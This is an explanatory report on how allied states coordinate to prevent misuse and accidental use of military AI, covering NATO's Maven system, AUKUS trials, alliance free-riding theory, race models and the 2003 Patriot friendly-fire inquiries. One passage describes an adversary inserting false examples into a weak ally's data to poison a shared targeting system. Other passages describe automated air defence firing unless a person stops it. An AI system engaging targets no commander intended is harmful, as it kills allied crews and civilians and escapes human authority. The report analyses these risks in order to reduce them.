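# How Allied States Coordinate to Prevent the Misuse and Accidental Use of Military AI

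## What allies are trying to prevent, and the bodies they work through

Military AI is software that armed forces use for tasks that once required human judgement, such as recognising a tank in drone video, ranking incoming missiles by danger or proposing what to strike next. Allies worry that an adversary may use AI against them, often with chips, parts or models made by allied companies, and that their own systems, or a partner's, may use force that nobody intended. They have responded with common rules, joint trials, trade restrictions and promises to other states.

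On 9 February 2026, at a training ground in Cincu, Romania, French soldiers kept watch at an observation point while Romanian and Polish soldiers fired a HIMARS rocket launcher as part of Dynamic Front, a US Army artillery exercise with 23 NATO members. Stars and Stripes, in *NATO artillery exercise tests cross-border “kill chain” across Europe* (2026), reported that allied units linked six networks across five countries in a sixth of the time earlier exercises had needed. One of the systems, ASCA, let gunners send fire missions directly between different national fire-control computers instead of reading them out.

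Soldiers call the steps from detecting a target to striking it a kill chain, and at Dynamic Front different allies could carry out different steps. The commanders want to be able to track and strike 1,500 targets in 24 hours. Col. Jeff Pickler told reporters that this would take automation and AI, because there will never be enough people to process the data. The newspaper's account doesn't describe software picking the targets. If such software were used, a French sensor might detect a vehicle, and a program at headquarters might classify it as an enemy launcher and put it at the top of a list. A Dutch officer would then approve the strike, and a Romanian battery would fire.

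Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have already tried something close to the first half of that chain. In July 2025 an Australian patrol aircraft carried algorithms that the three countries had developed together. The Australian Department of Defence says the software analyses data from all three countries' sonobuoys (floating listening devices dropped from aircraft) and helps crews find submarines faster than operators could alone.

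Now suppose the vehicle was an ambulance. The program may have misread the image, or the Dutch officer may have assumed that the French had identified the vehicle by eye, while the French assumed that the officer would check. Either case is accidental employment, which means the use of an AI-enabled military system when no responsible commander intended it, or against a target that none intended. The term covers malfunction, misidentification and misunderstood authority. Misuse is an adversary's use of AI for attack, espionage or repression, for example to steer drones at the Romanian battery or to break into the network that feeds it.

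An enemy can also cause an accident. The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists, lists jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyber attack and infiltration of the supply chain among the ways such weapons may fail, along with human error, coding errors and malfunctions. If an adversary feeds false signals to the French sensor and the battery destroys the ambulance, this still counts as accidental employment, because an allied weapon fired in a way no allied commander intended, even though the adversary wanted that result. The distinction between accident and misuse matters mostly because they need different remedies. Denying an adversary chips can help limit its drones, but keeping an allied officer from trusting a bad recommendation takes better training.

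### Terms

The narrowest official term is "unintended engagement", meaning force that hits people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The term comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which is meant to make such failures rarer and less harmful. Accidental employment also covers force that hits the intended target but that the commander did not intend to use. For example, a crew might shoot down the aircraft it aimed at because it wrongly believed it had permission.

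An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The US definition, printed in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The 2023 version drops the word "human" before "operator", but the change is smaller than it looks because the Pentagon now defines an operator as a person, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023). The definition excludes programs that only recommend targets, even if people rarely reject their advice. It therefore leaves out much of the risk, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

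A state's authority threshold is the point at which its rules require a human decision before force is used. Allies with different thresholds can still connect their weapons. Interoperability, the technical ability of different states' systems to exchange data and operate together, does not determine who must approve which actions.

"Verification" has two meanings in this field. Engineers verify a system when they check that it meets its specification, and validate it when they check that it suits its task. NATO uses the word this way in its revised AI strategy, where it plans an alliance-wide network for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. This report calls all four "system testing". In arms control, verification means checking whether another state is keeping an agreement, which this report calls "compliance verification". An arms inspector may lack the code, test data and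 cooperative builder that an engineer usually has, and the other state may have reasons to hide what the inspector is looking for.

### Where armed forces use AI

Air defence leaves operators the least time to think. Stars and Stripes reported that planners of the Dynamic Front exercise assumed allies in a large war would have to stop at least 600 incoming missiles and drones a day, and perhaps twice as many. Software merges the tracks from many radars, sorts friend from foe, and suggests an interceptor or, in some modes, launches it. Sharing those tracks between countries is hard. Early rounds of Project Flytrap, a series of counter-drone trials with American and allied troops, exposed the limits of existing networks once crews combined many sensors and large volumes of live data, according to the U.S. Army's *Army enhances C-UAS data flow and interoperability during Project Flytrap 4.5*.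 A later round was part of a NATO plan for the eastern flank. *Defeating the swarm*, published by DVIDS, describes the plan as connecting operating systems across nations and using AI to process data and strike faster.

Partners can shoot each other down without autonomous weapons. On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti forces destroyed three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. U.S. CENTCOM, in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed Kuwaiti air defences. AVweb, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, later relayed reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter had fired the missiles while responding to drones. The US military had not publicly confirmed those reports. If they are right, a pilot took the shots, and a ban on autonomous weapons would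 not have prevented the shootdowns.

Drones that find their own targets address a different problem, the loss of the radio link. An operator flies the drone towards an area, and if jamming cuts the signal, onboard software recognises a vehicle and keeps steering towards it. More autonomous versions search an area unaided. Radio hardly carries under water, so undersea drones have to operate by themselves for long periods. The three AUKUS countries chose equipment for undersea drones as their first joint flagship project in this field. The Australian Institute of International Affairs, in *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*, welcomed the gain in surveillance and strike options but warned of escalation risks that governments have barely explored.

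Decision-support software for targeting is used at headquarters. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. NATO acquired its own version in 2025. The system combines data from many sources into one picture, and staff build applications on top of it. Col. Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven team, told a Brussels conference in 2026 that "we are moving out to connect a multinational sensor-shooter kill chain." AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* adds that his team had connected 15 systems in under a year. It also cites reports that the American version helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or roughly one every 86 seconds. Staff can prepare targets in advance and many people can work at once, so this rate does not show how long anyone spent on each target, but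 it gives a sense of how quickly people have to approve strikes.

In cyber operations, AI finds software flaws that attackers can exploit or defenders can repair. In June 2026, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies jointly warned that AI was shortening the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is exploited, and that adversaries were already using AI to move faster. The agencies expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months.

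An AI error would do the most harm in nuclear warning. Satellites and radars watch for missile launches, and software can help analysts tell a launch from a harmless flash or a faulty sensor. Leaders may have only minutes to act on that assessment. A dangerous false alarm could also come from an adversary's system, so allies have an interest in the reliability of those systems too, even though they will never see them.

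### Who can decide what

NATO has 32 members and makes decisions by consensus. Its members can agree on standards, buy systems together and adopt common principles, such as the six for the responsible use of AI that they adopted in 2021. Each member keeps control of its own weapons and its rules for using them. NATO's AI strategy describes the alliance as "a platform between Allies" for exchanging information and good practice.

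AUKUS is a partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its first part covers nuclear-powered submarines, and under its second, Pillar II, the three countries jointly develop advanced technology, including AI and autonomy. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS advanced capabilities* gives 2027 as the expected start of deliveries for the undersea drone project. The partners can commit money, people and test ranges, but their commitments don't bind other countries. Speed is an explicit aim, and GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous, AI-enabled sensing systems* describes trials meant to minimise the time between sensing an enemy target and acting on it.

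The Five Eyes are the three AUKUS countries plus Canada and New Zealand. They share intelligence. The law firm Alston & Bird explains that their cyber agencies also coordinate on threats and issue joint guidance for companies and critical infrastructure. The guidance is not binding.

The AI Partnership for Defense, which the United States set up in 2020, is looser still and cannot make rules for its members. The Pentagon's AI office described it as a forum where 16 defence institutions exchange good practice on matters such as ethics, data and interoperability (CDAO, 2025). The office that hosts the partnership became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the office's head promised to continue existing partnerships "uninterrupted", and that its website had stopped naming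 all but two of its leaders.

Unlike the other bodies, the European Union can make law that binds its 27 members, including law on export controls, the legal limits on selling or transferring listed goods, software or know-how abroad. But its members keep command of their armed forces, and they exempted military systems from the EU's AI Act. The GLOBSEC US Foundation contrasts the EU's aim of technological sovereignty with NATO's aim of interoperability, and fears that the two will build defence AI systems that cannot work together.

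The United States, Japan and the Netherlands, home to the leading makers of chipmaking machines, have aligned their chip-related export controls through negotiation since 2023, without a treaty or secretariat. Each government licenses exports by companies under its own jurisdiction, though US rules also apply to some foreign products that depend on US technology.

The United States belongs to every one of these bodies except the EU, and its partners know how much they depend on it. In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said of the NATO and Five Eyes partners that "they don't have the scale that we do" (The Next Web, 2026). The Estonian International Centre for Defence and Security (2026) argues that European governments had assumed American weapons would keep meeting the principles both sides had agreed on, and that the second Trump administration has since set many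 of those concerns aside to move faster against China. Some Europeans are looking for alternatives to American systems. The Dutch House of Representatives has asked for a replacement for Palantir within two years, and the French army has tested its own command system.

### Main dates

- March and April 2003: US Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the invasion of Iraq.
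- November 2012: The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09.
- 2017: The Pentagon started Project Maven.
- 2020: The AI Partnership for Defense began.
- September and October 2021: The three AUKUS governments announced their partnership, and NATO adopted its first AI strategy.
- October 2022: The United States imposed broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
- January 2023: The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09.
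- April 2023: AUKUS partners put jointly developed AI on each other's surveillance drones for the first time, at Upavon in England, an event that the Australian Department of Defence described in *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023).
- July 2024: NATO revised its AI strategy.
- October 2024: AUKUS operators in the United States steered uncrewed systems off Australia, and operators in Australia steered systems off the US coast.
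- March 2026: Kuwaiti forces shot down three American fighters.
- 22 June 2026: NATO's Maven reached what the NATO Joint Warfare Centre, in *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), called a major milestone, with all the functions that the alliance's operational command had required. The Five Eyes agencies published their warning the same day.
- 8 July 2026: NATO leaders announced a shared "warfighting cloud" and the adoption of "powerful AI models" in NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration*.
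- 21 November 2026: States meeting in Geneva gave experts two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons and left open whether it would bind anyone, as Jurist reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### Kinds of evidence

Allies are trying to prevent certain strikes and attacks, and events that never happen leave little to study, so researchers use several approaches. Theorists can explain why governments with the same goal still hold back from cooperating, but their results depend on what they assume governments gain and lose by cooperating. Accident investigators have the best evidence on causes because they can draw on logs, wreckage and witnesses. However, they have few cases, and the best documented involve older automation than today's.

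Experimenters can change one condition at a time and observe how people or language models make decisions in a simulated crisis, where nobody will die. Lawyers can compare allies' written rules, but this doesn't show them how a tired crew applies those rules. Engineers can use trials to learn whether systems connect and how they perform in the scenarios tested, but an enemy will look for scenarios that weren't.

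To study misuse, analysts trace chips through trade records, take apart captured drones and examine intrusions. They can establish what an adversary obtained, but have to estimate what it would have obtained without the controls. Diplomatic records show what governments were willing to promise. Technical studies examine whether anyone could catch a government breaking such a promise. Researchers can test a detection method in a laboratory, but they cannot make a rival state give them access.

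## Theory: why states with a common interest still fail to coordinate

### Who pays for the common defence

In 1964 the United States spent 9% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg spent 1.7%, although both belonged to NATO and faced the same enemy. Olson and Zeckhauser argued in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) that the small allies were following their interests, although some observers attributed such gaps to a lack of responsibility.

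Their argument rests on the idea of a collective good, which has at least one of two properties: nobody can feasibly keep a group member from enjoying it, and one more member can enjoy it at little or no extra cost. Deterrence has both. Once the alliance is defending Germany and France, defending Belgium too costs almost nothing, whether or not Belgium pays.

Each government buys defence until the cost of another unit equals its value to that government alone. This is too little for the alliance as a whole, which would do best if its members kept buying until the cost of another unit equalled its value to all of them combined. Suppose a large country would buy ten units on its own and a small one would buy four. Once they are allies and the large country has bought its ten, the small one already has more than it wanted and buys none. In practice the small country would still buy some, because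 free protection leaves it richer, but it would pay less than its share.

Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by national product and by the share of it they spent on defence. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. This is modest evidence from a small sample. Portugal, the second poorest in total income, had the second highest share, and was fighting an independence movement in Angola unrelated to NATO. Spending on the alliance's common depots and pipelines offers a more persuasive comparison. The allies had agreed in advance what percentage of any cost each would pay, and the correlation was negative (-0.54), so smaller members tended to pay more relative to their income. The cost-sharing rule probably wasn't the only reason, since these facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the host country's property.

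Much of the work of making military AI safe is a collective good of this kind. An ally that collects thousands of labelled radar tracks, or finds a flaw in a targeting program, pays the whole cost of that work but can share the result for very little. On this theory, we would expect the United States to do most of the system testing, smaller allies to rely on it, and the allies together to test too little. A state has even less incentive to invest in safety when the victims of its accidents are from another country. The fighters that Kuwaiti forces shot down were American, so the United States bore the loss even though Kuwait most needed better identification procedures.

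There are reasons to expect less free-riding than this. An army that tests its software also protects its own soldiers, and *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler 1993) surveys later "joint product" models that include both private and shared benefits. Free-riding also fades in extreme danger. Britain, for example, didn't reduce its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American strength grew. But danger may make governments buy more weapons while leaving less time to test those weapons. Olson and Zeckhauser thought lecturing small allies was useless and preferred fixed cost shares. These would suit a joint test centre as well as they suited pipelines.

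### The least careful ally

Allies' contributions of tanks can be added together, but some kinds of protection are only as good as their weakest part. An enemy will attack a city wall at its lowest point, however high the rest is. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) gives the rule as X = min xᵢ, meaning that the protection everyone gets (X) equals the smallest individual contribution.

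The weakest-link rule discourages free-riding because no member can make up for what another leaves undone. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with players who contributed in turn. Their results supported the prediction that free-riding is lowest under this rule and highest when only the largest contribution counts.

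Coordination problems start when members have different costs or benefits. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies Hirshleifer's rules to computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's effort. Each person gains a value v if the system works and bears a cost c for each unit of effort. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody has a reason to work harder than the person with the lowest ratio of v to c. A group of identical people chooses the best level of effort, whatever its size. But if costs differ, each newcomer may have the highest cost yet, so reliability tends to fall as the group grows. NATO is large enough for such differences to matter.

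Allies can also get stuck at a low level of security that none of them wants, because if each expects the others to guard their networks badly, none gains by guarding its own well. A common standard helps because each ally then knows what to expect of the rest. In Varian's model, a court sets a level of due care and makes anyone who falls below it pay for the failure. Allies can adopt a similar standard, but they have no court to make violators pay.

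Some arithmetic shows how much one careless ally can matter. If each of n allies has a yearly chance p of a serious accident with military AI, and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When the risks differ, we multiply together each ally's chance of getting through the year without an accident:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Take ten allies with invented risks: 0.5% a year for nine of them and 5% for the tenth.

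| What changes | Chance of at least one accident in a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.2% |
| The nine careful allies halve their risk | 7.1% |
| The tenth ally halves its risk | 6.8% |
| The tenth ally reaches 0.5%, like the others | 4.9% |

If nothing changes for ten years, the chance of at least one accident in that time is about 62%. The nine states may reduce the risk more by paying for the tenth's testing and training than by improving their own. A rich ally that refuses to pay because it considers the arrangement unfair could end up less safe.

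The allies' individual risks sum to 9.5%, close to the joint risk of 9.2%, so removing one percentage point of risk lowers the joint risk by roughly the same amount whichever ally does it. The tenth ally matters because it has so many points to remove. Improvements by the other nine still cut the joint risk by about two percentage points, whereas in a pure weakest-link case, under Hirshleifer's rule, they would achieve nothing. A shared network is closer to the pure case, since an intruder needs only one way in.

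The formula also assumes that accidents are independent, so that an accident in one country makes an accident in another neither more nor less likely. That is reasonable if the allies use different software and their crews make unrelated mistakes. But suppose all ten use the same program to recognise targets, and each year there is a 0.5% chance that a hidden flaw causes an accident in all ten countries at once. The chance of any accident in a given year is then 0.5%, compared with 4.9% for ten separate programs with the same risk. The average number of accidents per year is the same in both cases, but ten air defence networks failing on one night would be far more dangerous than ten failures spread over two centuries.

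Sharing can also spread the weakest ally's risk to everyone. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that when several countries' data feed a common system, a rival can find the country with the weakest data security and insert false examples into its data. If the tenth ally's 5% risk became a 5% chance of failure in all ten countries at once, the average number of accidents would rise from about 0.1 to 0.5 a year.

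### Abandonment and entrapment

Even an ally that pays its share and tests its systems has to decide how closely to tie itself to its partners. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described the competing fears of abandonment, when a partner fails to honour its obligation, and entrapment, when a partner drags an ally into a fight over interests the ally doesn't share. Strong support for a partner makes abandonment less likely but may encourage the partner to take risks.

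A government can restrain its ally by leaving some doubt about whether it will help, but that doubt also makes it harder to deter the enemy. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, saw that Britain's closer ties with France and Russia were alarming Germany. He did little to calm the Germans because he feared losing the French and Russians if he tried.

Governments face the same choice when they connect their military AI systems. Suppose an ally gives its partners a live radar feed but insists that its own officer approve every launch that relies on it. This protects the ally from a war started by another state's software, but a partner under missile attack may see the delay as abandonment. National rules on when a human must decide also differ, so one ally's ordinary procedure can look to another like a lack of commitment. Even a request to see a partner's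 test records may be taken as a sign of distrust.

*Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, from the American research organisation RAND, reports that scholars have not identified any war in which the United States fought for a partner that had turned aggressive because of an American commitment. Milder pressures, such as a wish to look reliable, did contribute to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. The lack of such cases is a good reason not to exaggerate the risk of entrapment for the United States, but it is less reassuring for a small ally that fears being drawn into an American war. It also doesn't address conflicts that begin by accident.

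Snyder considered the dilemma milder in Cold War NATO than in the alliances of 1914, because in a world of two superpowers their partners had few alternative allies. His theory implies that if European governments come to doubt American support, fear of abandonment will influence their decisions more. They may then hesitate to complain about a powerful partner's unsafe system.

### When an inspection reveals too much

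Allies also want rivals to accept limits on dangerous systems, and both sides could save money by agreeing, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors checking for cheating may also learn things that would help their own side in a war. Fear of cheating alone isn't enough of an explanation, they argue, because a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

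In their model one state might arm in secret while the other watches. A promise not to arm is believable only if cheating doesn't pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects it. S is the surplus from an agreement, which the watching state can offer as a reward and withdraw if it discovers cheating. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than under punishment, k is the programme's cost, and δ (less than 1) discounts the future. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. Better detection raises the left side, so no promise is credible below a minimum level of transparency.

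The second condition protects the state that lets inspectors in:

1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W is what the watching state could get by attacking or arming, using what its inspectors had learned. N is what the other state would get once it had new weapons, and V is what that state would get without a deal if its programme had not yet succeeded. The right side is the total value in dispute over all periods, and the 1 on the left is the value for the current period, which the two sides share before either can break the deal. The two sides' best ways of breaking the agreement must not be worth more in total than there is to divide. W grows as inspectors see more, so transparency also has a maximum safe level. When unaided spying isn't good enough, an agreement is possible only if the minimum level of transparency is no higher than the maximum. If inspectors learned nothing that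 helped their state attack or arm, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit this well. Battleships took years to build and spies could count them, so the great powers limited them without inspectors. But aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so only inspections could have reassured everyone. Britain resisted inspections. The Admiralty feared they would reveal how low its stocks had fallen, which its political head called the "bareness of the cupboard".

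Coe and Vaynman's reading of Iraq is more debatable. They show that Saddam Hussein had reason to fear inspectors, because the office that hid his weapons programmes also guarded his life. They conclude that the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war if inspections had not threatened his safety. But this assumes that Washington was willing to leave a disarmed Saddam in power, and they also describe a covert American campaign to overthrow him.

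Military AI looks hard to limit by agreement. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the wider problem of limiting a weapon without losing the civilian benefits of the same technology. A government can copy AI software quickly and run it on ordinary computers, so inspectors need more access to verify compliance. But an inspector who sees a target recognition program and its training data may learn which disguises fool it, which limits how much access a state can safely allow. AI might help inspectors sort through satellite images, but *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) cautions that states can use information collected for monitoring to gain a military advantage.

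The trade-off should be much less severe between allies, because they have little reason to plan wars against each other, but it still exists. An ally that opens its software to joint testing may expose a company's secrets or an embarrassing weakness, and an enemy might steal the results from a partner's network.

### More data and less time

Lin-Greenberg's article is the only one in this group that deals directly with AI inside alliances. He argues that AI worsens old difficulties, starting with sharing intelligence. Allies usually share finished reports, which leave out most technical detail. To train and run a shared AI system, they may need to exchange huge quantities of raw images and signals, which can show exactly what a country's sensors detect and miss.

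Members also adopt technology at different speeds. In the 1999 air war over Kosovo, many NATO members had few precision weapons or lacked the training to use them, so a handful of countries carried out most of the campaign. Lin-Greenberg expects a similar division between allies with and without military AI, and some resentment among those doing more.

His stronger argument is that allied governments reach decisions by bargaining, and a faster war leaves them less time for it. This has happened before. Until 1978, analysts thought that the Soviet Union and its allies would need 30 days to prepare an invasion of Western Europe, which gave NATO leaders about a week to decide how to respond. Soviet modernisation cut the preparation time to 14 days and the decision time to four days. NATO responded by improving its communications and giving senior commanders more authority to order defensive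 measures. Allies can respond to AI in the same way, but a junior commander might then use force in a way the governments never wanted, or obey an order that an enemy has faked with a cloned voice.

Allies may also disagree about whether to trust an AI system's output. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2018 survey in which 13% of Japanese respondents trusted AI, compared with 25% of Americans and 43% of Turks. This is weak evidence, because public trust in AI in general is a poor guide to how a trained officer treats a particular system.

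He offered the article as a framework for later research, and some of it has dated. Dynamic Front showed that allied units can now link their networks much faster than before, though negotiations between governments seem harder to speed up.

### Complexity, races and the case for speed

Faster connections may create new dangers. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that some systems will eventually fail however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't easily see, and one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Small faults can then combine into a disaster. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because the possibility is built into the system, not because they are frequent. Adding safety devices doesn't always help, because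 each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

A kill chain that crosses borders can have both features. For example, a French update might change how a sensor program calculates its confidence in a target, while a program at headquarters still treats any score above 90% as near certainty. Both programs could pass their national tests, and the error would appear only when they worked together. Perrow also saw a problem for managers, because unexpected interactions require people on the spot who can improvise, but fast processes require strict procedures set from above. NATO faces much the same choice when it decides how much authority to give local commanders.

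Critics of Perrow studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and found organisations that ran hazardous systems with few accidents, thanks to constant training and a habit of reporting small errors. His theory is also hard to refute, since a long safe record may only mean that the accident hasn't happened yet. Still, his advice that designers build in pauses and keep some systems separate is useful, even though it slows the systems down.

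Competition makes governments reluctant to slow down for safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

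When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut ε in safety raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds about ε/n to the risk of disaster, where n is the number of teams. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

s = μ/(en)

or full safety if this comes to 1 or more. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to 60% for five teams and to zero for two. Joint projects should therefore help, both by reducing the number of teams and by giving them less reason to fear each other.

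More surprisingly, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams learn each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival feels pressed to cut corners. This complicates Coe and Vaynman's argument for inspection. Their model concerns knowledge of whether a rival is keeping a promise rather than how capable it is, but an inspector will often learn both.

Armstrong and colleagues modeled a single race with an enormous prize. Armed forces introduce many systems over many years, and the army that comes second can usually catch up, so the paper's percentages are not forecasts for military AI. A model like this can show how sensible governments might end up with too little safety, but not how often they do.

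The model also leaves out the best reply to it, which is that speed can itself make people safer. In the model, a team gains speed only by giving up safety. For an air defence crew, being faster may be safer, because an interceptor that launches too late protects nobody. Lin-Greenberg notes that a missile attack on Europe would leave no time for political consultation, which is why NATO considered letting lower-level commanders decide in circumstances agreed in advance. Faster software can also give people more time. If it finds a suspected launcher ten minutes sooner, an officer could spend those minutes checking that the target isn't an ambulance. NATO has promoted AI in similar terms, describing it as fundamental to "precise and timely decision-making", according to *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

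The reply is convincing for incoming missiles but weaker for most other targets, where waiting is rarely as dangerous. Even in air defence, commanders may use the minutes they save to strike more targets instead of checking each one. To judge whether a faster system is safer, allies need to measure how many attacks it stops that a slower one would miss, and how many friendly or civilian targets it hits that a slower one would not. They need to do this with the crews and time pressure they expect in war.

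## Accident investigations: how coalition forces came to fire on the wrong target

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and allied crews operated about 60 Patriot air defence batteries, each with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that they engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of those engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. Patriot crews also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

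### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The crew of an American Patriot battery were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming at them. The battery sent an electronic IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

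An RAF Board of Inquiry worked this out from the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements by British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board's findings, including eight groups of contributory factors.

One factor was the set of criteria Patriot's computer used to recognise hostile missiles, which included their flight path and a failure to answer IFF. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

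The identification system failed on both sides. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Ground crew had checked it before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft had reported nothing wrong, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. Some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit, and the crew could follow the procedures for flying with a broken IFF only if they knew it had failed.

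The battery could send the encrypted challenge, Mode 4, but it didn't have the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft were using. The Board counted the missing codes as a factor. But they may have made no difference if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set.

The Patriot crew also had a poor view of the surrounding airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the unit was working on its own, not that a machine was choosing targets. It concluded that with a wider view, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

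Training made the crew less likely to wait before firing. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and drilled them on generic threats instead of on Iraqi weapons or false alarms. If this crew had held fire a little longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting is easier to recommend in hindsight, because a delay could have killed the crew if the computer's first classification had been right.

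US Central Command, which ran the war, held its own inquiry. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, reports that investigators blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed the rules. The British agreed that the crew had complied, but considered the rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft, a problem that disciplining the crew would not have fixed.

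The two governments also had to fix different things. Britain could repair its transponders and retrain its aircrew, but the Patriot software, training and rules of engagement were American. The return route was a shared problem. The air headquarters in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Patriots. The procedures for returning aircraft had been written without allowing for the batteries' locations.

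The Board's 12 recommendations included research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail, closer coordination between airspace planners and those who ran operations, and a full copy of the report for the American investigators. The head of RAF Strike Command added an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. On the American side of the problem, the Board could only ask British liaison officers at Central Command to follow up on what the United States did.

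### Automatic mode and the F/A-18

The shootdowns did not surprise John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise the shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where commanders would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. The guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles that arrived too fast for people to manage each step. Hawley warned against relying on automatic mode in an unpublished paper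 in 1992, but the Army later cut the training and experience of its crews.

Hawley's account vindicates him, so it calls for some caution, but the Defense Science Board reached much the same view. It described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software, and judged this a poor match for the war in Iraq. The British inquiry described the Tornado's loss as a crew's decision to fire and did not state the Patriot's operating mode, so it is hard to tell how much automatic operation contributed to that case, though it may have been decisive in the next one.

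On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. According to Central Command's findings, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also recorded a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the aircraft and decided that a missile was heading for the battery. Each unit's report made the other units more confident. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lt. Nathan White.

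Three reports that agree are strong evidence only if their errors are independent. If each post had a 1% chance of mistaking an aircraft for a missile, and the errors were independent, all three would make the mistake one time in a million. If the errors all came from the same fault, all three would make it about one time in a hundred.

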